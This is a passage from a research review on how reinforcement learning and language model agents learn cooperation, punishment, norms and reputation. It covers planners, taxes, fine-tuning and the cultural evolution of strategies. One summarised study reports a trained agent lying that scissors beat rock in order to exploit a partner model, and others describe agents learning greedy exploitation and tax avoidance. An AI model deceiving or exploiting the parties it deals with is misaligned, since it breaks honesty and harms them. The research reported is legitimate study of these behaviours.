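Two kinds of evidence support this. Populations that did more punishing early in training spent less time poisoned later. The correlation was −0.79 under one taboo and −0.39 under two, though the latter could be chance with only 15 populations. Köster and colleagues also took agents out of training and put each one alone in an empty room with a single berry or a marked agent. Those trained with two taboos were quicker to zap the marked agent and more reluctant to approach the poisonous berry. This second test is better evidence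 because it shows what individual agents had learned, without the influence of their group.

Enforcing the pointless taboo gives agents practice, but each successful punishment lowers the group's total score by 20 points, the value of five healthy berries, and agents also learn to give up a harmless food. Once they can enforce the useful taboo, the pointless one has only drawbacks. A designer who controls training could perhaps drop it at that stage, or give agents the same practice by staging violations of the useful taboo, but Köster and colleagues tried neither.

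*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), which introduced the term "silly rules", had already argued that such rules can help a group. In its formal model, groups with more silly rules get higher payoffs, provided that the rules themselves don't reduce payoffs. The silly rules help by giving agents more chances to see whether the group enforces its rules. In Köster and colleagues' game, the extra taboo was worthwhile for a time even though enforcing it substantially reduced rewards.

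### Who should do the punishing

In both of these experiments, the designer rewarded agents for punishing the right targets. *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2025) tests what happens without that reward, and whether reputation and partner choice can compensate for its absence.

Dasgupta and Musolesi used groups of five reinforcement learning agents that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. They tested direct punishment, third-party punishment and both together, each with and without partner selection. After each round, an agent can punish its own partner under direct punishment, while an uninvolved agent decides whether to punish under third-party punishment. With partner selection, agents use everyone's public reputation to choose whom to play for the next ten rounds. Cooperating adds 1 to an agent's reputation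 and defecting subtracts 1. Punishing a defector adds 2, and punishing a cooperator subtracts 3.

An agent that punished another lost 10 points, and its target lost 3. In one version, agents that punished a defector got 7 points back, for a net loss of 3. None of the six combinations produced cooperation, because the agents didn't learn to punish. A good reputation could attract partners, but not enough to make up for the loss. In the other version, agents got 12 points back, for a net gain of 2, and all six combinations led to cooperation.

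Dasgupta and Musolesi ran each combination 20 times for 2,000 episodes. They tracked eight measures, including the rate of cooperation, the group's total reward, the share of punishments given to defectors, and the kinds of agents that agents chose as partners. The table compares the results when punishing a defector earned a reward.

| Who could punish | Cooperation at the end | Group reward at the end | Effect of adding partner selection |
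|---|---|---|---|
| Partners only | Lowest | Highest | More cooperation and higher reward |
| Third parties only | Higher | Intermediate | Slightly slower learning |
| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest | Slightly slower learning |

The ranking by cooperation is the reverse of the ranking by reward because agents punished cooperators. Under direct punishment, the agents began with a long period of defection and misdirected punishment. Defectors were so common that the agents had many chances to learn that punishing them increased reward. They began to punish defectors from about episode 140 and eventually punished almost nobody else. Cooperation rose sharply around episode 350. As defectors became scarce, the agents punished less. This reduced the reward they lost by punishing, but it left about a tenth of the agents defecting even with partner selection.

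Cooperation rose early under third-party punishment, but the agents never stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that the early rise left too few defectors for the agents to learn whom to punish. This fits Köster and colleagues' finding that agents need violations to practise on. When partners and third parties could both punish, there were twice as many opportunities for mistakes.

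When an agent mistakenly punishes a cooperator, the two agents lose 13 points between them. Punishing a defector loses them only 1, because the environment gives 12 points for each correct punishment. If a platform had to supply those points itself, the total loss from a correct punishment would also be 13. Direct punishment would probably still do well with that loss counted, since its agents punished least by the end.

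Reputation helped only when agents used it for some decisions. When Dasgupta and Musolesi removed punishment and partner selection, but let agents see reputations and each other's previous moves, all the agents ended up defecting. With partner selection, agents learned to choose cooperators almost every time. But when agents could also see reputations while deciding whom to punish, defection spread. Punishing agents for what they have just done seems to work better than punishing them for their record. The reputations in these experiments were complete and accurate, which real ones seldom are. Groups of up to 30 agents behaved much like groups of five.

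*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) criticises earlier methods for relying on reputation systems or assuming that punishing benefits the punisher. It aims to have agents learn an effective punishment policy instead.

### Learning whose rules count

Groups often have a chief, court or other authority that announces the rules, and a newcomer needs to know whether the group follows it. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) gave a language model agent a component for working this out. They describe the authority as helping the group reach a correlated equilibrium, in which agents follow a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and none can gain by ignoring it while the rest obey.

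The agent, which runs on GPT-4, joins a farming village with instructions to be a good citizen. At the start of each time step, one or more chieftains announce which fruit to harvest. The other villagers follow fixed scripts and criticise anyone who harvests the wrong fruit. Before acting, the agent predicts whether the community would criticise each option and whether each chieftain would. It then uses the Weighted Majority Algorithm to give more weight to chieftains whose verdicts match the community's, and avoids actions likely to draw criticism.

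Sarkar and colleagues first tested a village where everyone ignored the only chieftain, who called for apples. An agent without the component kept picking many apples even though the villagers criticised it. An agent with the component also picked apples when there was only one other villager, but almost never when there were five. In another test, the villagers followed one of several rival chieftains. The agent with the component chose that chieftain's fruit at least 90 per cent of the time in every setting, while the agent without it often failed to settle on that fruit.

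These tests measure conformity more than cooperation. An agent that is good at finding out what a group will criticise would fit in equally well in a village that enforced a harmful rule. Sarkar and colleagues told the agent that the village does better when everyone harvests the same fruit, but they didn't model this benefit. They also ran each setting only three times. Current models may not need the extra component.

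Language models can also learn from reading about others' punishments, which Vinitsky and colleagues' agents couldn't do. Those agents learned whom to punish by watching others, but they learned to behave mainly by being zapped themselves. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that people can learn from a sanction they only hear about in gossip. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where a punishment is a number that an agent tries to avoid. For a language model, a report that someone else was punished becomes part of the text it responds to, and even without further training, this can make it less likely to do the same thing.

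*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) gives a detailed theoretical account of how norms can emerge through correlated equilibria. *NormGym* (2026) tests how well newcomers, either AI models or people, learn existing norms in simulated places such as a café. A newcomer who doesn't know the local norm might have to order at the counter and then leave. Six to ten agents share the space, and when one is sanctioned, a red X marks it for one step. Some norms depend on social group, shown by shirt colour, so the newcomer may have to work out whom a rule applies to as well as what it forbids. The other agents follow scripts, as in Sarkar and colleagues' village, so a newcomer can learn the norm but cannot change it.

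## Rewards and penalties applied during training, and what remains when they stop

Vinitsky and colleagues' agents received their internal reward for punishing throughout the experiment, so the experiment didn't test whether the norms would last without it. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) tested a similar question in a much simpler system. They added a planner that rewarded and penalised agents as they learned. After they switched the planner off and let the agents keep learning, cooperation survived in some games but not in others.

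### A planner that anticipates how agents learn

Two agents repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each agent has a single parameter, θ, which sets its probability of cooperating, and no memory of earlier rounds. After each round, it adjusts θ in the direction that would raise its own expected payoff. The planner sees both agents' choices and can raise or lower either agent's payoff by up to 3 points.

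The planner tries to maximise the agents' combined payoff from the game itself, which excludes its own payments. Ordinary trial and error is a poor way to learn this, because a payment has no effect on that total in the round when the planner makes it. It matters only later, through what the agents learn from it. Baumann and colleagues therefore have the planner predict each agent's next adjustment. Agent i changes its number by

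Δθᵢ = ηᵢ ∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Vᵢᵖ)

Here Vᵢ is the agent's expected payoff from the game, Vᵢᵖ is what it expects from the planner, ηᵢ is its learning rate, and ∇ᵢ is the slope with respect to θᵢ. The planner has adjustable numbers of its own, θₚ, which determine what it pays for each outcome. It changes them by

Δθₚ = ηₚ [ Σᵢ ηᵢ (∇ₚ∇ᵢVᵢᵖ)ᵀ ∇ᵢV − α ∇ₚ‖Vᵖ‖ ]

where V is the combined payoff. For each agent, the sum multiplies how far a change in the payments would push that agent's θ by how much the group would gain if θ moved that way. The last term makes the planner economise, by charging it at a small rate α for whatever it hands out or takes away.

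In the prisoner's dilemma in the table below, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 point whatever the other does, and raises the combined payoff by 2. Both agents start with a 0.25 probability of cooperating, where a small increase in θ raises that probability by 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19, times the increase. If the planner adds a bonus b for cooperating, the push on θ is 0.19 × (b − 1). Each extra point of bonus adds 0.19 to the push, and each unit of increase in θ raises the combined payoff by about 0.38. Both effects are positive, so the planner keeps raising the bonus, and the agents start to cooperate more once it passes 1.

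Baumann and colleagues trained agents for 4,000 rounds with the planner and another 4,000 without it, and repeated this ten times for each game. In the third game, chicken, an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator but does worst if both defect.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if both cooperate | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| Payoff if both defect | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |
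| Payoff to a lone defector | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Payoff to a lone cooperator | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mutual cooperation, never a planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Mutual cooperation, with the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Mutual cooperation, after switching it off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

The planner gave out less in rewards and penalties as training went on. At first it rewarded cooperation, which was rare, so it gave few rewards. Once the agents usually cooperated, it switched to penalising defection. A reward of 1.5 for cooperating and a penalty of 1.5 for defecting give an agent the same incentive, but when the agent cooperates 99 per cent of the time, the rewards average about 1.5 points a round and the penalties about 0.015. In the prisoner's dilemma the total fell towards zero, but the agents still needed the planner. They were responding to a penalty that they hardly ever incurred,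 and they went back to defecting when it was removed.

### Why cooperation lasted in the stag hunt

Baumann and colleagues attribute the difference to whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the game without the planner. Suppose an agent's partner cooperates with probability q. Cooperating then earns 3q on average in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 1 + 3q, which is 1 point more than cooperating for any q. In the stag hunt, defecting earns 1 + q, so cooperating is better when q is above one half.

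The agents start with a probability of cooperating of q = 0.25, at which an agent playing Stag Hunt expects a payoff of 0.75 from cooperating and 1.25 from defecting. Without the planner, both learn to defect. The planner only has to raise q above 0.5, after which the game's own payoffs lead the agents to full cooperation and sustain it.

In chicken, an agent does better by cooperating only if its partner cooperates less than two-thirds of the time. If both agents almost always cooperate when the planner stops intervening, each gains by defecting, but once one defects regularly, the other does better to keep cooperating. The 53.8 per cent figure is an average over runs that varied widely (standard deviation 29 points), and some runs may still have been changing when the experiment ended. The combined payoff still stayed at 5.73 out of a possible 6, because a lone defector in chicken lowers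 the total by only half a point.

Poor information about payoffs also reduced cooperation least in the stag hunt. In the main experiment, the planner could calculate expected payoffs exactly. When it had to estimate them from play, mutual cooperation fell to 61 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and 52 per cent in chicken, but only to 96 per cent in the stag hunt. Estimating payoffs also raised the average payment per round in the prisoner's dilemma from 0.77 to 3.31 points.

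Restricting the planner to moving points between the agents reversed the ranking of the games. Cooperation stayed high in chicken (98.9 per cent) and fairly high in the prisoner's dilemma (91.4 per cent), but averaged 69 per cent in the stag hunt. The spread suggests that about seven in ten stag hunt runs succeeded and the others failed completely. In chicken, the planner can support cooperation by fining a lone defector and paying the fine to its victim. In a stag hunt, the agents get stuck when both defect, and a planner that can only redistribute points can't make that outcome worse for both of them.

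Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, tested temporary rewards without a planner by letting each agent give its partner 10 points out of its own reward. In a game played once, a gift lowers the giver's payoff whatever anyone else does, so Wang and colleagues proved that no agent gives in equilibrium and that the option to give leaves the original equilibria unchanged. Agents do give early in training, while they are still trying out actions, and these gifts can compensate a partner that hunts alone.

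One experiment used stag hunts in which two agents who hunt together get 2 points each, an agent who forages always gets 1, and an agent who hunts alone loses 2, 6 or 10. Hunting is worthwhile only if an agent is 75, 87.5 or 92 per cent sure that its partner will hunt too. Over 1,024 runs of each version, gifts raised the share that ended with both agents hunting from 0 to 19.0 per cent in the riskiest version and from 8.6 to 21.4 per cent in the middle one. In the safest version the share fell slightly, from 25.4 to 22.0 per cent, perhaps because the extra actions made exploring harder. Temporary gifts can therefore help agents reach a cooperative equilibrium that already exists, but in most of these runs the agents did not reach it.

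Baumann's agents have no memory, which limits how far the prisoner's dilemma result generalizes. They can't retaliate because they can't remember what their partners did, so only the planner penalizes defection. If agents can remember and play the same partner repeatedly, mutual cooperation may be an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation learned in training might then continue after the planner's rewards and penalties stop.

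### Payments between agents, and taxes

The agents can also learn to reward one another. In Yang, Li and colleagues' *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), each agent has one neural network that chooses its actions and another that sets the rewards it gives the others. It updates the second network after the recipients have learned from its rewards, so as to raise its own reward from the environment minus what it gave away. In one test game, an agent earns 10 points by leaving through a door that opens only if another agent pulls a lever, which loses that agent 1 point. Pairs of agents using this method came close to the best possible combined score of 9, while ordinary learners never cooperated. Ordinary learners with an added "give reward" action succeeded only sometimes, because the benefit of giving a reward appears in later episodes and they learn from the current one.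 The lever-puller was still receiving rewards from its partner at the end of training. Without them it would lose a point with each pull, so on Baumann and colleagues' reasoning the cooperation should end when the partner's rewards do. The method also doesn't guarantee fairness. In a prisoner's dilemma with an ordinary learner, an agent using the method rewarded the learner for cooperating and then defected against it.

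In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train a planner that taxes agents who gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. The planner sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten simulated years and shares the revenue equally. Training can easily become unstable because the planner and the agents keep adapting to each other, so Zheng and colleagues first exposed the agents to random taxes, which taught them to respond to any rates, and then let the planner optimise. With four agents, the learned taxes scored 8 per cent higher than a standard formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez on a welfare measure that gives more weight to low earners, and 12 per cent higher on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. High earners also learned to shift income between years to pay less tax. *A Survey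 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the ranking of tax systems depends on how the designer measures welfare and on whether the simulation includes all the ways agents can respond. The taxes stayed in force throughout, and the agents were trained to adapt to current rates, so there is no reason to expect their behaviour to outlast a tax.

### Training language models to cooperate

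A language model usually stops learning when it goes into use, so it doesn't drift back to defection as Baumann's agents did. Whether it keeps cooperating depends on whether the behaviour carries over to situations that training didn't cover, and on what any later training rewards.

Tennant and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language model agents (trained existing models further) on a repeated social dilemma. One reward penalised the agent for defecting against a cooperator, and another was the total payoff of both players. The agents learned the intended strategies and, according to *MoralReason* (2025), also applied them in similar games.

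In Baumann's prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 2 for defecting against a cooperator cuts the lone defector's payoff from 4 to 2, which produces the stag hunt in the table. Under the welfare reward, each agent instead receives the combined payoff, which is 6 when both cooperate, 4 when one does and 2 when neither does. Cooperating then earns an agent 2 points more whatever the other agent does, so it cooperates even with a partner that always exploits it.

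Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, measured how costly that is. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, all open models with up to about 8 billion parameters, on three games that each last ten rounds:

- A prisoner's dilemma, with the actions labelled A and B so that the models wouldn't simply recognise the game.
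- A game of dividing hats, books and balls, in which both agents know what each item is worth to the other.
- Trust-and-Split, in which the agents divide ten coins after exchanging one message each. Each agent has a private rock, paper or scissors hand. The coins are worth 10 points each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point each to the other.

In Trust-and-Split, both agents do best over time if they report their hands honestly and let whoever values the coins more take them all. That gives each agent an average of 50 points a round. If both always ask for everything, each gets five coins and averages 27.5 points.

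When each agent learned only from its own reward, every model learned to play greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them had initially scored above the greedy level. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told the truth about their hands and then each asked for all the coins. This matches what Baumann's agents did after the planner was removed. The models had some tendency to cooperate from their earlier training, and further training on selfish rewards removed it. A company that trains a cooperative model and then fine-tunes it to get the best deals for its users could accidentally remove that tendency too.

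Piche and colleagues' remedy, Advantage Alignment, changes how strongly training reinforces each action. An action's "advantage" is how much better things turned out than average after the agent took it. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A¹. Advantage Alignment adds a term that includes the partner's advantage, A²:

weight at round t = A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ × Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ  (summed over earlier rounds k < t)

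The sum of the agent's earlier advantages is positive if it has recently done well and negative if it has done badly. γ makes older rounds count less, and β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose that β and γ are both 1, and that an action leaves the agent 1 worse off and its partner 2 better off. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to 2, the weight is −1 + 2 × 2 = 3, and training reinforces the generous action. If they add up to −2, the weight is −5, and training discourages it. The agent learns to be generous only when things have gone well with this partner.

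The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split, for agents built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Combined reward | Combined reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Combined reward | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
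| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Combined reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on the combined reward are the best partners for each other but the easiest to exploit, a risk Huang and colleagues warned of with prosocial agents. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lose little to greedy partners but give up some of the gains from cooperation. When playing each other in the game of dividing items, they got about 86 per cent of the highest possible total. They also take some advantage of unconditional cooperators, so the training hasn't made them generous in general.

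Piche and colleagues then froze a trained agent and trained a new one against it, using only the new agent's own reward. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI running with little reasoning, the new agent began to exploit its partner after about 50 training steps. Sometimes it claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano also led to exploitation. Against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent learned to cooperate, because cooperation earned it the most reward.

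The agents trained by Piche and colleagues cooperate for the same reason Baumann's stag hunters did, which is that cooperation earns them more than constant defection. They follow something close to tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. With Piche and colleagues' payoffs, an agent that always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. An agent that always cooperates gets 30, though it could get 32 by defecting only in the last round. Memory and retaliation make cooperation worthwhile in a game where Baumann's agents could sustain it only under a planner.

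The method is still unreliable. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in greedy play; the other six averaged about 46 points, compared with 41.6 across all eight. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo 3, another open model, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed outputs. Training also requires access to the other agent's rewards, which competing companies may not want to share, although the finished agent doesn't need them. The test against new learners kept the reciprocating agent frozen, so it doesn't show whether that agent would keep its strategy if it also continued training for its own reward.

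### New games, new labels and longer memories

Piche and colleagues tested their agents against unfamiliar partners, but in the games the agents had trained on. Tennant and colleagues did try other games, but *MoralReason* argues that these were so similar to the training game that it's hard to tell how far the moral strategy generalised. It also objects that this kind of training is based only on the final choice, not the reasoning behind it. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tunes GPT-4o on worked examples instead of rewards. The examples are the choices that a purely self-interested agent or a morally motivated one would make, but they all come from one game, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first.

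Results from other kinds of training suggest treating transfer within an environment separately from transfer to a new one. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), which studies practical tasks rather than social dilemmas, found that what agents learned through reinforcement learning transferred well to easier and harder tasks in the same environment. A new environment can change the background knowledge an agent needs, what it observes and which actions it can take. Moving from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt with the same two buttons changes none of these, but moving to a negotiation over a software contract changes all three.

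Models may also respond to the words in a game more than to its payoffs. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the wording of a prisoner's dilemma but kept its structure. When the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, the larger models cooperated almost every time, whatever the payoffs. When the researchers renamed the actions Circle and Square, all four models played an erratic mixture of the two. A model rewarded during training for choosing an action called Cooperate may therefore learn little more than to choose that word. This is a good reason to use neutral labels, as Piche and colleagues did.

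A short test can also overstate how cooperative a model is. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99.1 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when shown one earlier round, and in 25.3 per cent when shown 80. Google's Gemma 3 12B cooperated every time with either amount of history. Both models played without reasoning first. *Coopshift* (2026) compares 21 versions of seven models, saved at successive stages of training, in seven social dilemmas. Showing forty earlier rounds instead of two lowered cooperation in every version that had been through supervised fine-tuning or later alignment training. The average drop was about 8 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 11 after later alignment training. Training models to follow instructions and satisfy users therefore seems to make their cooperation more fragile over long interactions. Deployed agents may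 deal with each other for far more than the ten rounds in Piche and colleagues' games.

None of these tests can establish what an agent prefers. Baumann's stag hunters cooperated 99.6 per cent of the time after the planner was removed, though each was still maximising its own points, so cooperation can last without any change in agents' goals. A collapse in cooperation doesn't show that training had no effect on a model's dispositions either, since Piche and colleagues' results suggest that later training can overwrite them. A more informative test would reverse the payoffs, so that the action that used to help the group now harms it. A model that had learned to pursue the group's total should switch actions, while one that had learned a habit would keep taking the old action. The test would also need to include settings that look nothing like a two-action game, because a model might switch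 only in games that resemble its training.

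## Language model agents that inherit strategies from successful predecessors

Users can replace the language model agents that earn least with new ones whose instructions are adapted from those of the most successful agents. The instructions then evolve from one generation to the next without further training of the model. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether cooperation can spread this way. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, so the study's design is now of more interest than its ranking of models.

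### The Donor Game

Twelve agents, all running on the same model, start with 10 units each. In every round they form random pairs of a donor and a recipient. The donor gives up as much as it likes, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Agents switch roles each round. The game lasts 12 rounds, but the agents don't know this, so they can't plan to stop giving just before the end.

Each agent first writes a one-sentence strategy, which it sees again whenever it decides on a gift. After the last round, the richer half survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and final scores, and each modifies those strategies to write its own. The process runs for ten generations.

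Gifts compound over the rounds, so small differences in generosity produce very large differences in final score. If nobody gives anything, everyone finishes with 10 units. If every donor gives half of what it has, agents finish with about 394 units on average, and if every donor gives 60 per cent, with about 931. The maximum average is 30,720.

Vallinder and Hughes designed the pairings so that agents wouldn't meet the same partner twice and couldn't repay a partner directly. With 12 agents playing 12 rounds, some pairs must meet again, but the prompt gives donors no record of their own past dealings. A donor can gain only if its generosity leads other agents to give to it later. This is called indirect reciprocity, and it depends on reputation.

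### Why stable norms need justified punishment

The simplest kind of reputation is an image score, which rises when an agent gives and falls when it refuses. Suppose that a gift costs the donor c and brings the recipient b, and that donors refuse only recipients they know to have a bad score. If the next donor has probability q of knowing an agent's record, an agent that refuses to give saves c but loses q × b on average. Giving is worthwhile if

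q × b > c

In Vallinder and Hughes's game, the benefit is twice the cost, so q must be above one half. After the first round, donors always see what the recipient last gave, so the condition holds easily.

Image scoring is still unstable because of second-order free riders, which in this game are agents that give to everyone. As in the public goods game, they can spread unnoticed while everyone cooperates. Image scoring also penalises enforcement, since an agent lowers its own score when it refuses to give to a free rider.

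Justified punishment solves the second problem. Under this rule, an agent in good standing keeps it after refusing to help a recipient in bad standing. If standing can only be good or bad, eight types of norm can keep cooperation stable, and all eight include this rule. The rule protects agents that punish defectors, whereas under Axelrod's metanorm, agents punish those that let defectors off.

The rule requires more information than an image score does. A's refusal to give to B, for example, may be justified if B gave nothing to C the round before. Vallinder and Hughes therefore show each donor a chain of up to three past gifts, starting with what the recipient gave and then what the agent it gave to had given before that. The chain is always accurate, but *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites work by Hilbe and colleagues showing that the eight norms can lose their stability when observations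 are private and noisy.

### How the three models behaved

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each model. Claude's agents learned to cooperate in three runs and failed in two. GPT-4o's average resources declined slightly in all five. Several Gemini runs improved for a while and then crashed.

Claude's success may depend on how generous the first generation is. In the three successful runs, first-generation agents gave 50, 53 and 54 per cent of their resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation can't get started below some threshold of initial generosity. That is plausible, but with only five runs, the three with the most generous starts would also be the three successes one time in ten by chance.

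In six generations of the best Claude run, the surviving agents had been more generous than those eliminated, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run. This suggests that Claude's agents had made generosity advantageous. When Vallinder and Hughes showed donors one past gift instead of a chain of three, Claude's improvement was weaker and Gemini's disappeared.

The longer chain may have helped because agents were using justified punishment, or simply because it gave them more information about how generous the population was. One of the evolved strategies supports the second explanation. A tenth-generation Claude agent first gave 62 per cent, and after that gave a weighted average of the gifts in the chain plus 19 percentage points, up to a cap of 89 per cent. It used a separate, lower scale for recipients that had given less than 24 per cent. Justified punishment would excuse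 A for giving little to a stingy B, but under this strategy B's stinginess either reduces the gift to A or makes no difference. If all agents followed this strategy, gifts would soon climb to the cap, and even an agent that gave nothing would receive at least a quarter of the donor's resources.

In a second version of the game, donors could also spend x units to remove 2x from the recipient. Claude's average score rose, GPT-4o's hardly changed and Gemini's fell substantially. Gemini's agents punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters, GPT-4o's in 1.65 per cent and Claude's in 0.06 per cent. Five runs contain about 7,200 encounters, so Claude's agents punished only about four times. The threat of punishment may have deterred free riding, but Claude's results varied so much between runs that the improvement could also be luck.

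### Separating selection from rewriting

Cooperation could also rise without selection. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were less generous. If Claude tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them, gifts would rise even with randomly chosen survivors.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran this kind of control on a different task. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, which differ only in their standing instructions, answer arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. When an agent goes bankrupt, the model creates a replacement by rewriting the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. One market fines agents for wrong answers, and another charges them for each token (roughly, a word or part of a word) they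 write. In the control, two randomly chosen agents are replaced each round.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The changes under random replacement were not statistically significant over ten runs, but accuracy rose about half as much as in the market that fined mistakes. Rewriting alone may therefore have a considerable effect. The Donor Game did not include the same control, so it's unclear how much of Claude's improvement came from selection.

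The market that charged for tokens also shows a risk of selecting agents by a single measure. It put no price on accuracy, but accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote less worked through the problems less. In eight of the ten runs, every final agent descended from a single founder, so selection had also removed most of the alternatives.

### Experiments with newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Vallinder and Hughes's experiment with current models, but related studies suggest that their ranking of models no longer holds. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. It also reports a rate of 56.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, nearly seven times that of an early Gemini model.

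In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a simulated population of 12, higher-scoring strategies spread until one type took over. When the three types started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral strategies narrowly led in the other two. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model, whereas its GPT-4o had come last in the Donor Game.

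When two-thirds of the population started out aggressive and 10 per cent of moves were flipped at random, aggressive strategies took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs. Chance alone would produce this in 67 per cent of runs, so selection had little effect. Partners in this game meet repeatedly, so the game tests direct reciprocity rather than reputation.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, kept the rule that no pair meets twice, but their agents did not inherit strategies from earlier generations. The four reasoning models they tested never donated when they had no information about how others had behaved. The same models donated in 69 to 100 per cent of rounds when recipients could post public messages about donors.

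Zhu and colleagues also proved that if everyone knows how many rounds there are, nobody gives in the only equilibrium where every threat is credible. A good reputation is worthless in the last round, so nobody gives then, which removes the reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the first. They criticise Vallinder and Hughes for using a game with a fixed end, but the criticism matters less because those agents didn't know when the game would end.

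Copying successful agents can also spread selfishness. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users who each choose one of three newer models and tell it to be selfish or collective-minded. Users are more likely to copy peers who earned more. The agents play three social dilemmas in which they see only how many others cooperated, so they can't build reputations.

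In groups of 64, selfish instructions spread to between 81 and 91 per cent of the population, and welfare ended between 4 and 23 per cent of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best. In groups of four, welfare was between 57 and 91 per cent on the same scale. Willis and colleagues think this is because a small group sometimes consists entirely of cooperators, who then earn more than most other agents and get copied. But in their public goods game, a contributor also loses much less in a small group. It gets back half of what it puts in when the group has four members, and about 3 per cent when it has 64.

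### Sharing a lake

Agents that draw on a shared resource face a related problem, since whoever takes the most may look the most successful until the resource runs out. Piatti and colleagues (2024) studied this with GovSim, a simulation in which language model agents harvest a renewable resource, talk to each other and reflect on what happened. The agents cooperated more when told what would happen if everyone took too much. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that larger models do better than smaller ones, and found that large models could sustain the resource even without being told this.

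GovSim's agents knew how their actions led to payoffs. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, withheld this information. Ten villagers fish in a lake, each choosing an effort between 0 and 1. The catch is proportional to effort and to the number of fish. Villagers eat a fixed amount each round and starve if their payoff falls below zero. If S fish are left after the harvest and the lake can hold K, the stock in the next round is

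S + r × S × (1 − S/K)

K is 300, and the growth rate r is 0.2 in a scarce environment and 0.6 in a rich one. Fish regrow fastest when 150 are left, at 1.5 per villager per round in the scarce environment and 4.5 in the rich one.

Gupta and colleagues tested altruistic and selfish starting beliefs in both environments, and also tested mixed groups. An altruistic villager might start with "Preserve the lake for future generations", and a selfish one with "Take as much as you can before others do". Villagers see each other's effort and total payoff, but not the formula connecting them. They can fine one another, revise their strategies, propose a policy for the community and vote on the proposals. No rule makes them copy richer villagers, so any imitation comes from seeing how others have done.

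The design draws on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources, including monitoring, collective choice and graduated sanctions. Visible effort allows monitoring, and the vote provides collective choice. But the sanctions aren't graduated, because every fine is the same size. The paper lists the cost of punishing as zero in its settings, so the experiment may not have tested costly punishment.

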